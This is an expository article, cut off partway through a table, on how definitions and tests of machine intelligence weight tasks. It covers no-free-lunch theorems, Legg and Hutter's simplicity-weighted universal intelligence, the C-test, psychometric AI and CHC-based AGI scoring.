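# Simplicity-weighted and human-relevant task distributions in definitions of machine intelligence

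## Why a measure of machine intelligence has to weight tasks

Machine intelligence is, roughly, an artificial system's ability to do well at many different tasks. Researchers who try to measure it usually want a single number for ranking systems. Proposals go back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a machine passes if human judges cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, a survey by Legg and Hutter (2007), also lists text compression, measures of child language development, human IQ tests, and sequence puzzles graded by their mathematical complexity. Much of the disagreement between such proposals is about which tasks count, and for how much. The rule that specifies this is the *task distribution*, or *weighting*.

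Human intelligence tests have the same problem. An IQ test that emphasizes logic puzzles can rank two people differently from one that emphasizes vocabulary, so testers have to decide how much each area should count. The choice is wider for machines because there is no agreed list of areas to test.

### The weighted sum

An *agent* is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, such as a program, a robot or a person. Formal work represents a task as an *environment*, a process that takes the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter illustrate this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) with a game in which each round the player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads. The player wins both coins for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. The player is the agent and the coin-tossing setup is the environment. With fair coins, exactly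 one head comes up half the time, so an agent that always guesses "one" earns an average of 50 cents a round, while an agent that guesses at random earns about 33 cents. An agent's *score* on a task is its expected reward, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, splits a task into an environment and a rule for grading what happens there, so that a chess program set up to reward losing counts as a different task from ordinary chess. He also adds a budget of computing time, memory and other resources, since a score may depend on how much of these the agent may use. The overall score then has the same shape in his work as in Legg and Hutter's:

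overall score of agent A = w₁ × (A's score on task 1) + w₂ × (A's score on task 2) + …

The numbers w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights. None is negative, and for convenience they add up to 1.

The weights given to tasks can determine which of two agents ranks higher, even when their scores on each task stay the same. Suppose agent A scores 0.9 at chess and 0.3 at translation, and agent B scores 0.4 at chess and 0.7 at translation. With equal weights, A leads, 0.60 to 0.55. With a weight of 0.3 on chess and 0.7 on translation, B leads, 0.61 to 0.48. A leads only when the weight on chess is above 4/9.

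The weights have this effect even if nobody writes them down. If a benchmark has three questions about chess and seven about translation, a plain average gives chess a weight of 0.3 and translation a weight of 0.7, as in the example. A task that the benchmark leaves out has a weight of zero.

### Why nobody can leave the weights out

Counting every task equally, in order to stay neutral, is arithmetically possible only for a finite list, and somebody still has to draw up that list. Legg and Hutter wanted to include every environment that a computer could simulate, and there are infinitely many. If each gets the same positive weight, however small, the weights add up to infinity, and if each gets zero, every agent scores zero. Averaging over the first thousand tasks, then the first million, and seeing where the average settles doesn't help much, because the result depends on the order of the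 list. A list that alternates chess-like and translation-like tasks will favour A in the example, but the same tasks reordered with two translations after every game of chess will favour B.

So the weights have to be uneven. Hibbard (2008) points out in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that if the total weight is finite and there are infinitely many environments, the weight must also approach zero as environments become more complex. Someone who thinks hard problems deserve the most weight can therefore favour them only up to some level of complexity. Hibbard's alternative is to cap the size of the environments, which makes their number finite and leaves the designer free to favour the complex ones, though the designer must then also choose the cap.

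Agents can also be judged by their worst task or their best. *AI Evaluation* (2014) lists both rules next to the average. In the example, B wins under the worst-case rule (0.4 against 0.3) and A wins under the best-case rule (0.9 against 0.7), so the choice of rule decides the winner just as the weights did. As a compromise, Majumdar scores an agent by the highest level it reaches on all but a small fraction of tasks, but measuring that fraction already requires a weighting.

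A deeper problem with weighting all tasks equally comes from the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which the mathematician David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, with William Macready as co-author for search problems. They concern averages over all possible problems of a given kind. For example, suppose an agent sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary string and has to guess the third. There are eight such strings. An agent that always repeats the last digit it saw is right on 000, 011, 100 and 111. An agent that always picks the opposite digit is right on the other four. Every other fixed rule also gets four out of eight, because each opening pair is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another, so skill makes no difference to the score over the whole set.

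If 000 and 111 instead get a weight of 1/4 each and the remaining six strings share the other half equally, the repeating agent scores 2/3 and the contrary agent 1/3. The agents differ in skill again because of the weights.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, makes the general point with a weighted sum much like the one above. An algorithm's performance on each problem is multiplied by the probability of meeting that problem, and the results are added up. Its overall performance therefore depends on how well its strengths match the problems it is likely to meet. Wolpert treats the even distribution as a device for proving things about uneven ones, and he stresses that the theorems do not recommend it. Averaging evenly over all possible weightings, instead of all possible problems, does not avoid the need to choose a weighting, because he proves that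 all search algorithms come out equal there as well.

These theorems are about search and prediction, and applying them to agents that act in an environment and collect rewards takes further work. Hibbard did this in a short paper for the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), with the full proof in the extended version of 2008. His environments are finite-state machines. Each has a fixed number of internal states, and each action determines its next state, an observation and a reward. He gives every machine with the same number of states the same weight, and he requires that no machine ever return to a state it has left. Under these conditions every agent's measured intelligence is the same, the plain average of the possible rewards. If rewards are 0 or 1, an agent that plans brilliantly and one that acts at random both score 0.5.

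The proof pairs environments that differ in a single reward. For any state and action, each environment that gives a reward of 1 when the agent takes that action in that state is paired with another in the collection that gives 0 at that point and is otherwise identical. Because the state occurs at most once, the agent cannot have learned which of the two it is in, and it behaves the same way in both up to that point. Each possible reward therefore occurs equally often, whatever the agent does, so in such a collection the past carries no information about the future. Hibbard concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

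Hibbard's result depends heavily on the requirement that states never recur. Hibbard admits that this may look artificial, but defends it on the grounds that, by the second law of thermodynamics, the universe as a whole does not return to an earlier state. Even if that is so, most tasks that people set for machines let the agent return to a familiar position and use what it learned there, and the pairing argument fails for those tasks. So Hibbard has shown that one natural-looking even weighting is useless, not that all of them are. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for the original setting. With a finite set of equally likely functions, all search algorithms tie if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that whenever it contains a function, it also contains every function made by shuffling which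 inputs get which outputs. They add that classes of problems that matter in practice are unlikely to meet this condition.

None of this makes general intelligence impossible, although some have read it that way. Legg and Hutter report this objection from Bruce Edmonds and reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because their weighting is not uniform. They are right, but, as Wolpert writes of similar replies, a preference for problems with short programs is an assumption about which problems occur, and it does not follow from the theorems. The theorems do rule out a flat weighting over all problems, the one candidate with some claim to neutrality. This is a small loss because, as *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) observes, a flat weighting over functions puts the vast majority of its weight on nearly random functions, where there is little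 to learn.

How far the weighting should depart from uniform is an open question. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the choice as a dilemma, because assuming more regularity in the problems allows an algorithm to do better on them but reduces the number of problems the measure covers. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) starts from the same theorem and takes human tasks as its reference point, whereas Legg and Hutter weight all computable tasks.

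### When the weights do not matter

Two people with different weightings must agree on how to rank two systems only when one system *dominates* the other, meaning that it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. A third agent, C, which scores 0.95 at chess and 0.75 at translation, dominates both A and B, so no weighting can put it behind either. Neither A nor B dominates the other, which is why changing the weights could reverse their order.

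Even when one system dominates another, the size of its overall lead depends on how the tasks are weighted. C leads A by 0.05 at chess and 0.45 at translation, so its overall lead can be anything between those figures. Anyone who wants to know how fast systems are improving, and not only whether they are, therefore needs weights.

Over a wide enough range of tasks, no system dominates all the others. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) gives the relevant version of the theorem, which is that for every learner there are tasks on which it fails while other learners succeed. (This also rules out the worst-case rule as a universal measure, since every learner's worst case is failure.) Hibbard constructs an example for AIXI, the idealised agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. His environment gives no reward for the actions AIXI would take in its first thousand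 steps, and full reward for a different series of actions. Some much simpler agent happens to produce that series, so it beats AIXI at every one of those steps. The environment is contrived, and most people would want to give it almost no weight, but that is already a judgement about how to weight tasks.

### Definition, test and threshold

Arguments about machine intelligence often confuse definitions, tests and thresholds. A *definition* states what intelligence is. A *test* is a practical procedure for estimating how much of it a system has. A *threshold* marks a point on the scale, such as "human level".

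Legg and Hutter insist on separating definition from test, partly because nobody can compute their measure exactly. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind. No one can check for every kind of regularity, so in practice people run a battery of statistical checks. If passing those checks were the definition, one could build a sequence with an obvious pattern that passed them all, and would have to call it random. So the objection that a measure is uncomputable counts against using it as a test, but leaves open whether it is a good definition. A definition assigns weights to tasks, and a test, which can sample only a finite number of tasks, has to sample them in a way that respects those weights.

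A test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures what it is said to measure. Part of the evidence for IQ tests is that scores agree with other signs of intelligence and predict things like later success at school. This evidence does not automatically carry over to machines. Legg and Hutter note that a program made of separate routines for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be next to useless at anything else. Testers can safely assume that no person is built this way. It is also unclear what a machine's score ought to predict. The same problem arises with animals. Legg and Hutter remark that if the standard were survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. *On the Measure of Intelligence* makes the strong claim that a "valid" measure of intelligence makes sense only within a frame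 of human values.

The threshold for human-level performance also depends on the weights. Suppose a typical person scores 0.60 at chess and 0.55 at translation. With equal weights, the person's overall score is 0.575, which puts A above human level and B below it. With weights of 0.3 for chess and 0.7 for translation, the person scores 0.565, which puts B above human level and A below it. Majumdar goes further, arguing that "human-level" defines nothing, since people differ enormously and there is no agreed set of tasks, way of combining them or resource budget. This seems too quick, because IQ testers also face a varied population and still get a usable comparison by fixing a reference group and a set of tests. It does follow that "human level" has no meaning until someone has fixed them.

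### The rival weightings

Four ways of weighting tasks have serious support. The first, Legg and Hutter's *universal intelligence*, covers all computable tasks and gives the most weight to those that a short program can describe. The second gives weight to the abilities that human mental tests measure. For example, one score for AGI is built on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, psychologists' hierarchy of those abilities. The third gives weight to work that people pay for. The fourth, meant for some safety purposes, gives weight to the tasks at which success would add most to the expected harm from an AI system.

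Each of the four weightings gives a definite ranking once someone has filled in the details, and each is convenient for someone, whether a theorist who wants proofs, a psychologist who has standardised tests, an employer or a regulator. Hibbard thought that a measure's usefulness depended mainly on how its weighting "abstracts from our world", which gives some reason for choosing one but leaves open which features of the world to keep. The question is what, besides convenience, could favour one of the four over the others.

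## The case for weighting tasks by simplicity

Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence, such as W. F. Dearborn's "capacity to learn or to profit by experience", and looked for common features. Nearly all the definitions describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Words like "profit" and "success" imply that the individual has a goal, though the definitions leave open which one. The emphasis on learning and new situations implies that the individual does not know in advance what it will face. Legg and Hutter combine these features by defining intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

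Their wording names no particular ability, such as memory or reasoning. Intelligence is the effect of whatever abilities an agent has, including any that humans lack. Only behaviour counts, so Legg and Hutter accept that a machine that looked up every answer in an impossibly large table would be intelligent if it did well across enough environments. They also leave out efficiency, which Majumdar includes through a resource budget. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because it had a smaller brain.

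### Agents, environments and rewards

Turning the definition into mathematics requires a way to give the agent a goal. The agent may not understand language, and a built-in goal would limit it to that one goal. The formal definition therefore uses rewards, as an animal trainer does. A dog always wants treats, but what it has to do for them changes from trick to trick. Similarly, the agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns reward.

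The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation o₁ and a reward r₁, the agent responds with an action a₁, and so on, which builds up a history o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂… The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action for any history. The environment, μ, is a rule that does the same for the next observation and reward. In the game with two fair coins, μ gives a reward with probability 1/2 after a guess of one head and 1/4 after a guess of none or two. If the coins were biased, μ would be a different rule, and an agent that kept count could notice the bias and change its guess.

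If rewards are simply added up, which agent scores higher can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by about 936 to 900. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards by a fixed factor per turn. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten turns away counts as about 0.42, and the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 turns ahead. Legg and Hutter reject this because any fixed horizon is too short for some task (looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess), and because each discount factor would define a different measure.

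They solve this by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, however long the interaction lasts. The agent's score in an environment, V(π, μ), is then its expected total reward, a number between 0 and 1.

This removes the discount factor from the formula, but the preference between early and late rewards remains within each environment. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives an example in which the reward for pressing the right button halves every turn, so most of the total depends on the first few presses. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) argue that the universe contains no rewards until something interprets its states as good or bad for an agent, as pain does for a person who touches something hot. Strictly, the limit on rewards therefore belongs to a separate goal system. They treat that system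 as part of the environment to keep the mathematics simple, which is why their definition requires the world to limit its rewards, though this may seem odd.

### Computable environments and their complexity

Legg and Hutter restrict the set of environments, which they call E, to those whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Including every probability rule of this form would make the range wider, but there are uncountably many such rules, so most have no finite description and no computer could run a test in them. Environments in E can still involve chance. No program can predict the tosses of a fair coin, but it can output the probability of heads, 1/2, which is all the definition requires. They add that no known physical law falls outside E. Even if someone discovered one, an agent that coped with a wide range of computable environments would most likely still do well in the real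 world, because computable approximations of physics are so accurate.

The next step is to measure how complex each environment is. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short program can print a zero in a loop. Most strings of that length have no such shortcut, and a counting argument shows why. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. For environments, Legg and Hutter use the fact that a computer can list all the members of E in order. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that outputs μ's position in the list. (A different reference machine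 can change these lengths, though only by up to a fixed number of bits for any two machines.)

The *universal intelligence* of an agent is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

Υ is the Greek capital upsilon, Σ stands for the sum, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each additional bit of complexity halves the weight, which Legg and Hutter consider natural because a bit has two possible values. The sum stays finite because no program the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another, which keeps the total of the weights at or below 1.

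The weights fall very fast. A 10-bit environment counts 2²⁰ times, or about a million times, as much as a 30-bit one. An agent that scores 0.1 lower than its rival in a single 10-bit environment has to score 0.1 higher in about a million 30-bit environments to make up for it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe roughly estimate that environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of the total weight. This is close to the 94% that results if 1-bit environments have half the weight, 2-bit environments a quarter, and so on (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16). On a real reference machine the shortest environments may be longer, but the weight will still be concentrated among the shortest ones.

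### The argument from Occam's razor

Because E is infinite, the weights have to be uneven, but that alone does not justify favouring simple environments at every level of complexity. Legg and Hutter argue from the agent's uncertainty about which environment it faces. Many hypotheses about the environment will be consistent with the agent's observations so far. More observations rule out some, but many usually remain, so the agent needs something besides the evidence to choose between them. The usual principle is *Occam's razor*, which is to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

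Legg and Hutter's first example is a typical intelligence-test question, which asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone answers 10, because the k-th number seems to be 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and then 58. A suitable polynomial can make the fifth number anything, so the four numbers alone are no reason to prefer 10. People who answer 10 are using Occam's razor, perhaps without noticing, and 10 is the correct answer on the tests. Legg and Hutter take this as a sign that using the razor well is part of what we mean by intelligence.

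The second example shows that an intelligent choice can turn out badly. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks "Yes or No?" He gives you the note if you say "Yes" and keeps it if you say "No", then moves on to the next. By the thirteenth note, any sensible person who has tried both answers will say "Yes" every time. But this man will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to the thirteenth note. Someone too dim to notice the pattern might say "No" and live. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. A measure based only on this game would rank the dim player higher, so Legg and Hutter want one that rewards the correct use of Occam's razor *on average*, even if it sometimes leads to disaster.

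Weighting by simplicity gives more weight to games with shorter programs. A program for the game in which "Yes" is always rewarded is short. The game with the gunman needs the same program plus an exception for the thirteenth note. If the exception takes ten more bits, the second game has about a thousandth of the weight of the first, so the player who keeps saying "Yes" gains much more from the first game than he loses from the second. If the two games counted equally, the loss could cancel the gain, as happens in Hibbard's paired environments.

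The strength of this argument depends largely on the words "on average", because an average already assumes some weighting. If a measure gave most of its weight to games with nasty exceptions, an agent that expected them would do best, and one could say that the measure rewarded the correct use of a different principle. The formula therefore cannot show that using Occam's razor is intelligent, and Legg and Hutter need other grounds for that claim. They appeal to the answer keys of intelligence tests and to the general view that preferring simple hypotheses is rational. This is convincing for short number sequences, but less so for arbitrary computable environments, about which hardly anyone has intuitions.

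They also appeal to the theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff founded in the 1960s. It uses the same weights, 2^(−K), as the starting probabilities of hypotheses, and Hernández-Orallo and Dowe write that the resulting predictions eventually pick up any regularity in the data. That is a strong reason for an agent with no other information to start from these probabilities, but it doesn't by itself show that an examiner should use them to score the agent.

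Even if the argument works, it supports giving simpler tasks more weight but doesn't determine how much more. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe mention a construction by the computer scientist Chris Wallace in which the weights fall very slowly and still add up to 1. With such weights the razor could still help on average, though less. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also doubt that steeply falling weights rank agents correctly. An agent that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above would score extremely well on Υ, but they see no clear reason to call it more intelligent than an agent that does reasonably well at everything.

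### Complexity and difficulty

Legg and Hutter consider a task difficult if even the simplest good solution to it is complex. A complex environment can therefore be easy, although many people think of intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. Their example is an environment full of intricate relationships between actions and observations, in which the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does. Describing this environment takes a long program, but doing nothing is a perfect strategy.

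They nevertheless weight environments by complexity because of the argument from Occam's razor. In that argument, a hypothesis is a model of the whole environment, including the parts that have no effect on reward. The razor favors the shorter model, regardless of how long a good strategy would be. For agents to benefit on average from preferring the simpler model, environments with simpler models must have more weight. Weighting by difficulty would instead reward a preference for environments that have simple solutions.

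The reply is consistent, but it means that Υ gives little weight to many easy tasks. An environment where every action earns full reward gets almost no weight if its irrelevant details take thousands of bits to describe. Easy tasks with short descriptions, such as one that gives every agent the same reward, get a great deal of weight, even though good and bad agents do equally well on them.

### How the measure ranks agents

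Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, but Legg and Hutter give informal arguments for how it would rank a few agents. A random agent misses even the simplest regularities, so its score is low, though above zero because some environments give reward whatever the agent does. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, does extremely well at chess, a fairly complex environment with a tiny weight, and badly almost everywhere else. They note that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

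A very basic learner should do better than either. It keeps a table of the rewards that have followed each action after each observation. 90% of the time it picks the action that looks best, and otherwise it acts at random. It fails in some simple environments, such as one that rewards alternating between "up" and "down", because the table doesn't record the agent's previous action. A learner that tracks the last two steps can solve this one. It will still get stuck in an environment modelled on a playground slide, where the agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, none for climbing, and sixteen times the resting reward for sliding down. It considers only the next reward, so it rests unless a random action sends it up the ladder. A third learner, which adds up the next two rewards it expects, will climb.

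Legg and Hutter rank these learners in order of flexibility, which matches intuition. The ranking is plausible but not proved. The second learner's longer memory gives it a larger table to fill, so where one step of memory is enough, it may learn more slowly than the first and earn less reward. Legg and Hutter assume that its gains on other tasks outweigh these losses, but they do not calculate either.

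AIXI, Hutter's theoretical design for a perfect agent, is at the top of the scale. It gives every computable environment a starting probability based on the weight 2^(−K) and adjusts these probabilities by how well each environment fits the history so far. It then considers every way the interaction could continue and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI, because that would require knowing K for every environment, and even if K were known, the calculation would take far too long.

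Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI's equations, so AIXI's first place is not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence. Hutter's theorems about AIXI are better evidence, including one showing that its performance approaches the best possible in every environment where a general agent can achieve this. Those environments include many standard problems of prediction, classification and control. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that this result concerns the long run, and that the choice of reference machine may matter a great deal in small environments.

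How humans would rank is unclear. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses. They allow that some learning algorithms might score almost as well as humans, or even better.

### The claimed advantages

Legg and Hutter claim several advantages for Υ over tests designed for people. One is that its scale is absolute, so an agent's Υ does not depend on how other agents perform. An IQ score measures someone against a reference population, usually people of the same age. Machines have no obvious reference population, and any chosen one would change with each new generation of technology.

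They also claim that Υ has no species or culture built into it. Every general model of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, which suggests to them that computation is more fundamental than the product of any one culture. They admit that changing the reference machine can change the order of two agents, but expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine is simple. Other researchers in this tradition still make similar claims. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues call their test for current AI models "human-agnostic". In their survey of tests, Legg and Hutter suggest that a tester who wants to take human knowledge into account could measure the complexity of environments relative to a body of background knowledge, such as Wikipedia. Environments that are easy to describe with Wikipedia's help would then gain weight,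 but the measure would depend on a particular culture.

Υ also covers the range from random behaviour to AIXI. Benchmarks stop being informative once systems answer every question correctly. This cannot happen to Υ in the same way, because E always contains more complex environments. But those environments carry very little weight, so two agents that have both mastered everything simple will have almost the same Υ, even if one is far better at complex tasks.

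The obvious disadvantage is that K is uncomputable. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for its job, one has to rule out every shorter program, and no general method can determine whether each of those will ever stop. Legg and Hutter again answer that a definition does not have to double as a test, and they compare their definition with that of randomness. The comparison is close because mathematicians can define a random sequence as one that no program can compress significantly, and that definition also rests on Kolmogorov complexity.

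### The C-test

A practical test based on program length was already available in the late 1990s. This was the C-test, which the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo developed, and which asks people to continue sequences of letters. Here are two of its items, as he gives them in *C-tests revisited* (2015):

- Difficulty 9: a, d, g, j, … (answer: m)
- Difficulty 12: a, a, z, c, y, e, x, … (answer: g)

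The first sequence moves forward three letters at a time. The second interleaves two sequences, one going backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and one going forwards in steps of two (a, c, e, g).

The difficulty ratings come from Kt, a computable relative of K that the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed. Each program that produces the sequence gets a score, which is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it takes, and Kt is the lowest of these scores. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps scores 20 + 10 = 30, while a 24-bit program that runs for 16 steps scores 24 + 4 = 28, so the longer program counts as simpler. Kt is computable because, once we have found a program that scores 30, only a finite number of programs could score lower, and each would have to finish within a limited number of steps.

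For the C-test, Hernández-Orallo chose sequences whose simplest pattern was much simpler than any alternative. This gives each item a clear right answer and makes that answer less dependent on the reference machine. People did worse on items with higher difficulty ratings, and their scores correlated with their results on an IQ test. So a measure of difficulty not based on psychology predicted what people find hard, at least for letter sequences. These results do not show that the C-test would work for machines. Other researchers later found that programs built for the purpose could do reasonably well on some IQ-test questions, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took as confirmation that the C-test measures only part of intelligence.

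Legg and Hutter see Υ as a generalisation of the C-test. Someone taking the C-test only has to predict what comes next, whereas an agent evaluated by Υ also has to choose actions that affect what happens later. They write that success in the real world takes more than being an "insightful spectator".

Hernández-Orallo disputes that Υ is the right generalisation, because the C-test weights its items differently. Its score multiplies the proportion of correct answers at each difficulty level h by hᵉ, where the tester chooses e, and adds up the results. Every level counts equally if e is 0, while an item of difficulty 14 counts about one and a half times as much as an item of difficulty 9 if e is 1. With weights of 2^(−h), the easier item would count 32 times as much as the harder one.

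Hernández-Orallo traces the disagreement to the difference between complexity and difficulty. In a letter sequence the two coincide, since the shortest program that generates the sequence is both the task and its solution. In an interactive environment they can differ, and he thinks difficulty is the better measure to use. He defines an environment's difficulty as the length of the shortest agent that does acceptably well in it. An 80-bit agent cannot do acceptably well at any task of difficulty above 80, because its success would make the task's difficulty 80 at most. Every agent therefore fails above some level of difficulty, so its total score stays finite even if all levels count equally. Steeply falling weights are no longer needed to keep the sum finite, and the only remaining argument for them is Occam's razor. A single level can still contain infinitely many environments, however,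 and he weights those by 2^(−K).

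## The case for human ability tests

Hernández-Orallo built the C-test from a theory of program length and only afterwards compared the results with IQ scores. Other researchers start with the tests that psychologists already give to people. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) turned those tests into a definition. In their first version, an agent is intelligent if and only if it excels at "all established, validated tests of ..." They called building such agents *Psychometric AI*, after psychometrics, the field that measures psychological properties, usually with tests. They thought that researchers who struggled to define intelligence had forgotten that psychometrics was already measuring it.

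### Psychometric AI and the charge of narrowness

Bringsjord (2011), in *Psychometric artificial intelligence*, traces the idea to Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, who complained in 1973 that psychologists each studied a small part of the mind and never put the parts together. One remedy he proposed was to build a single program that could take a standard intelligence test, such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS). The program would have to understand and carry out the instructions for each part of the test.

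One objection is that intelligence tests are too narrow. In the 1960s a program called ANALOGY could solve geometric puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", and few people would call it intelligent. The AI researchers Fischler and Firschein argued in 1987 that an IQ test could not show whether a machine was intelligent, because someone would have to prepare the machine specially for each kind of question. Bringsjord and Schimanski reply that this is true only of tests built around one kind of puzzle. The WAIS has many parts, and in one of them the examiner asks general questions in ordinary conversation, such as why car tyres are made of rubber and not plastic.

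They concede that even the WAIS covers only part of what people can do. Their second definition therefore requires "at least solid performance" on all established, validated tests of intelligence *and mental ability*, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. In one creativity test, people list unusual uses for tin cans. The second definition covers more abilities but sets a lower standard on each, since a system no longer has to excel.

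Neither version needs numerical weights. A system has to do well on every test, much as under the worst-case rule, and nothing outside the tests counts. The words "established" and "validated" leave the choice of tasks to psychologists rather than to the people building the machine.

In *A Note on Chances and Limitations of Psychometric AI*, Besold (2014) objects that engineers could satisfy the first definition with a separate program for each test and a switch that selects the right one. Legg and Hutter had made a similar objection to IQ tests. Bringsjord and Schimanski partly answer it, because they wanted their system to pass validated tests it had never seen, and a switch would not help with a new kind of test. But Besold thinks that requiring a system to pass every test anyone might ever validate is useless as a standard, so he takes the wider definition to cover only the tests available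 at a given time. That restriction lets engineers prepare for the tests in advance, but without it an evaluator could never finish testing.

Besold also points out that psychometric tests measure intelligence only indirectly, through performance on tasks that psychologists associate with it, so a system could pass them all and still lack something that nobody had tested. He nevertheless recommends them for tracking progress because, unlike Turing's test, they give numerical scores and provide a target, the human average.

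Bringsjord and Schimanski's robot, PERI, illustrates Besold's worry. One part of the WAIS, Block Design, asks people to arrange blocks to match a picture. PERI divides the picture into pieces, checks whether the available blocks match them, and tries another division if they do not. It can work out any arrangement in under a second. In *Psychometric AI*, Schimanski (2006) then turned to a test that asks people to put jumbled snapshots into an order that tells a plausible story, which required further research. A psychologist can reasonably expect a person who is very good at Block Design to do fairly well at the snapshots too, but PERI's success with blocks does not support the same expectation, because its block algorithm only solves block puzzles.

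### How test scores become a list of abilities

The psychologist's expectation comes from correlations between people's test scores. Psychologists use the same correlations to decide which mental abilities there are.

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. He proposed that performance on all of them depended partly on a single *general factor*, g. Researchers look for such factors using *factor analysis*, a method for finding a small number of underlying quantities that could produce the observed correlations.

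Suppose scores on vocabulary and number series correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and block design at 0.48, and number series and block design at 0.42. If g is all that the tests share, the correlation between any two is the product of their *loadings*, where a test's loading is its correlation with g. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for number series and 0.6 for block design fit all three correlations (for example, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56). The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in people's scores on it that g accounts for, which is 64% for vocabulary and 36% for block design.

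Three tests are a weak check, because three loadings can usually fit three correlations. Suppose a fourth test, reading comprehension, correlates at 0.49 with number series and 0.42 with block design. Its loading is then 0.7, so its correlation with vocabulary should be 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. If the actual correlation is 0.75, vocabulary and reading must share something besides g, and the analyst adds a verbal factor.

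With many tests, this process produces a hierarchy. At the bottom are narrow abilities, such as induction or associative memory. Those that go together especially closely form broad abilities, such as visual processing. The broad abilities correlate with one another as well, and a factor analysis of those correlations gives g at the top. The American psychologist John Carroll set out these three levels in 1993, after reanalysing more than 460 sets of test data. CHC theory combines his hierarchy with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who had separated reasoning about new problems from acquired knowledge. (Horn did not accept g, so even the theory's namesakes disagreed about the top level.)

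*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human cognition. It reports that, by the 2000s, almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals followed the theory, explicitly or implicitly. The paper refers readers to the theory's critics but does not discuss their criticisms.

CHC theory is attractive for weighting tasks because no AI researcher chose the areas it covers. They come from data on people, collected over a century by psychologists who mostly had no interest in how machines would score. A benchmark with seven chess questions and one translation question is mostly about chess, but in a factor analysis, seven chess tests would correlate so strongly that the analyst would probably group them as a single ability.

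Factor analysis still cannot find an ability that nobody has written a test for. It also relies on differences between people, so it tends to miss abilities that nearly everyone has. For example, almost all adults can recognise a chair, so they would nearly all get the same mark on a test of this, and the results could show very little about how abilities group together. But a machine might fail the test, and that failure would matter a great deal.

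A list of abilities also doesn't determine how much each should count. The loadings on g are the closest thing to weights in the data. In people, tests of reasoning usually have higher loadings than tests of simple speed, so an evaluator could use the loadings to count reasoning for more, though Hendrycks and colleagues count the two equally.

### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues number more than thirty. Most are AI researchers, but they include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop CHC theory. They define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Versatility is the breadth of a system's abilities, and proficiency is how good it is at each. They argue that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a test for it should cover human abilities.

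"A Definition of AGI" scores AI systems on ten domains, each worth 10%, and counts a system that reaches 100% as AGI. It scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. The table also gives the points available for each part of a domain.

| Domain | How the ten points divide | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Commonsense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8% | 9% |
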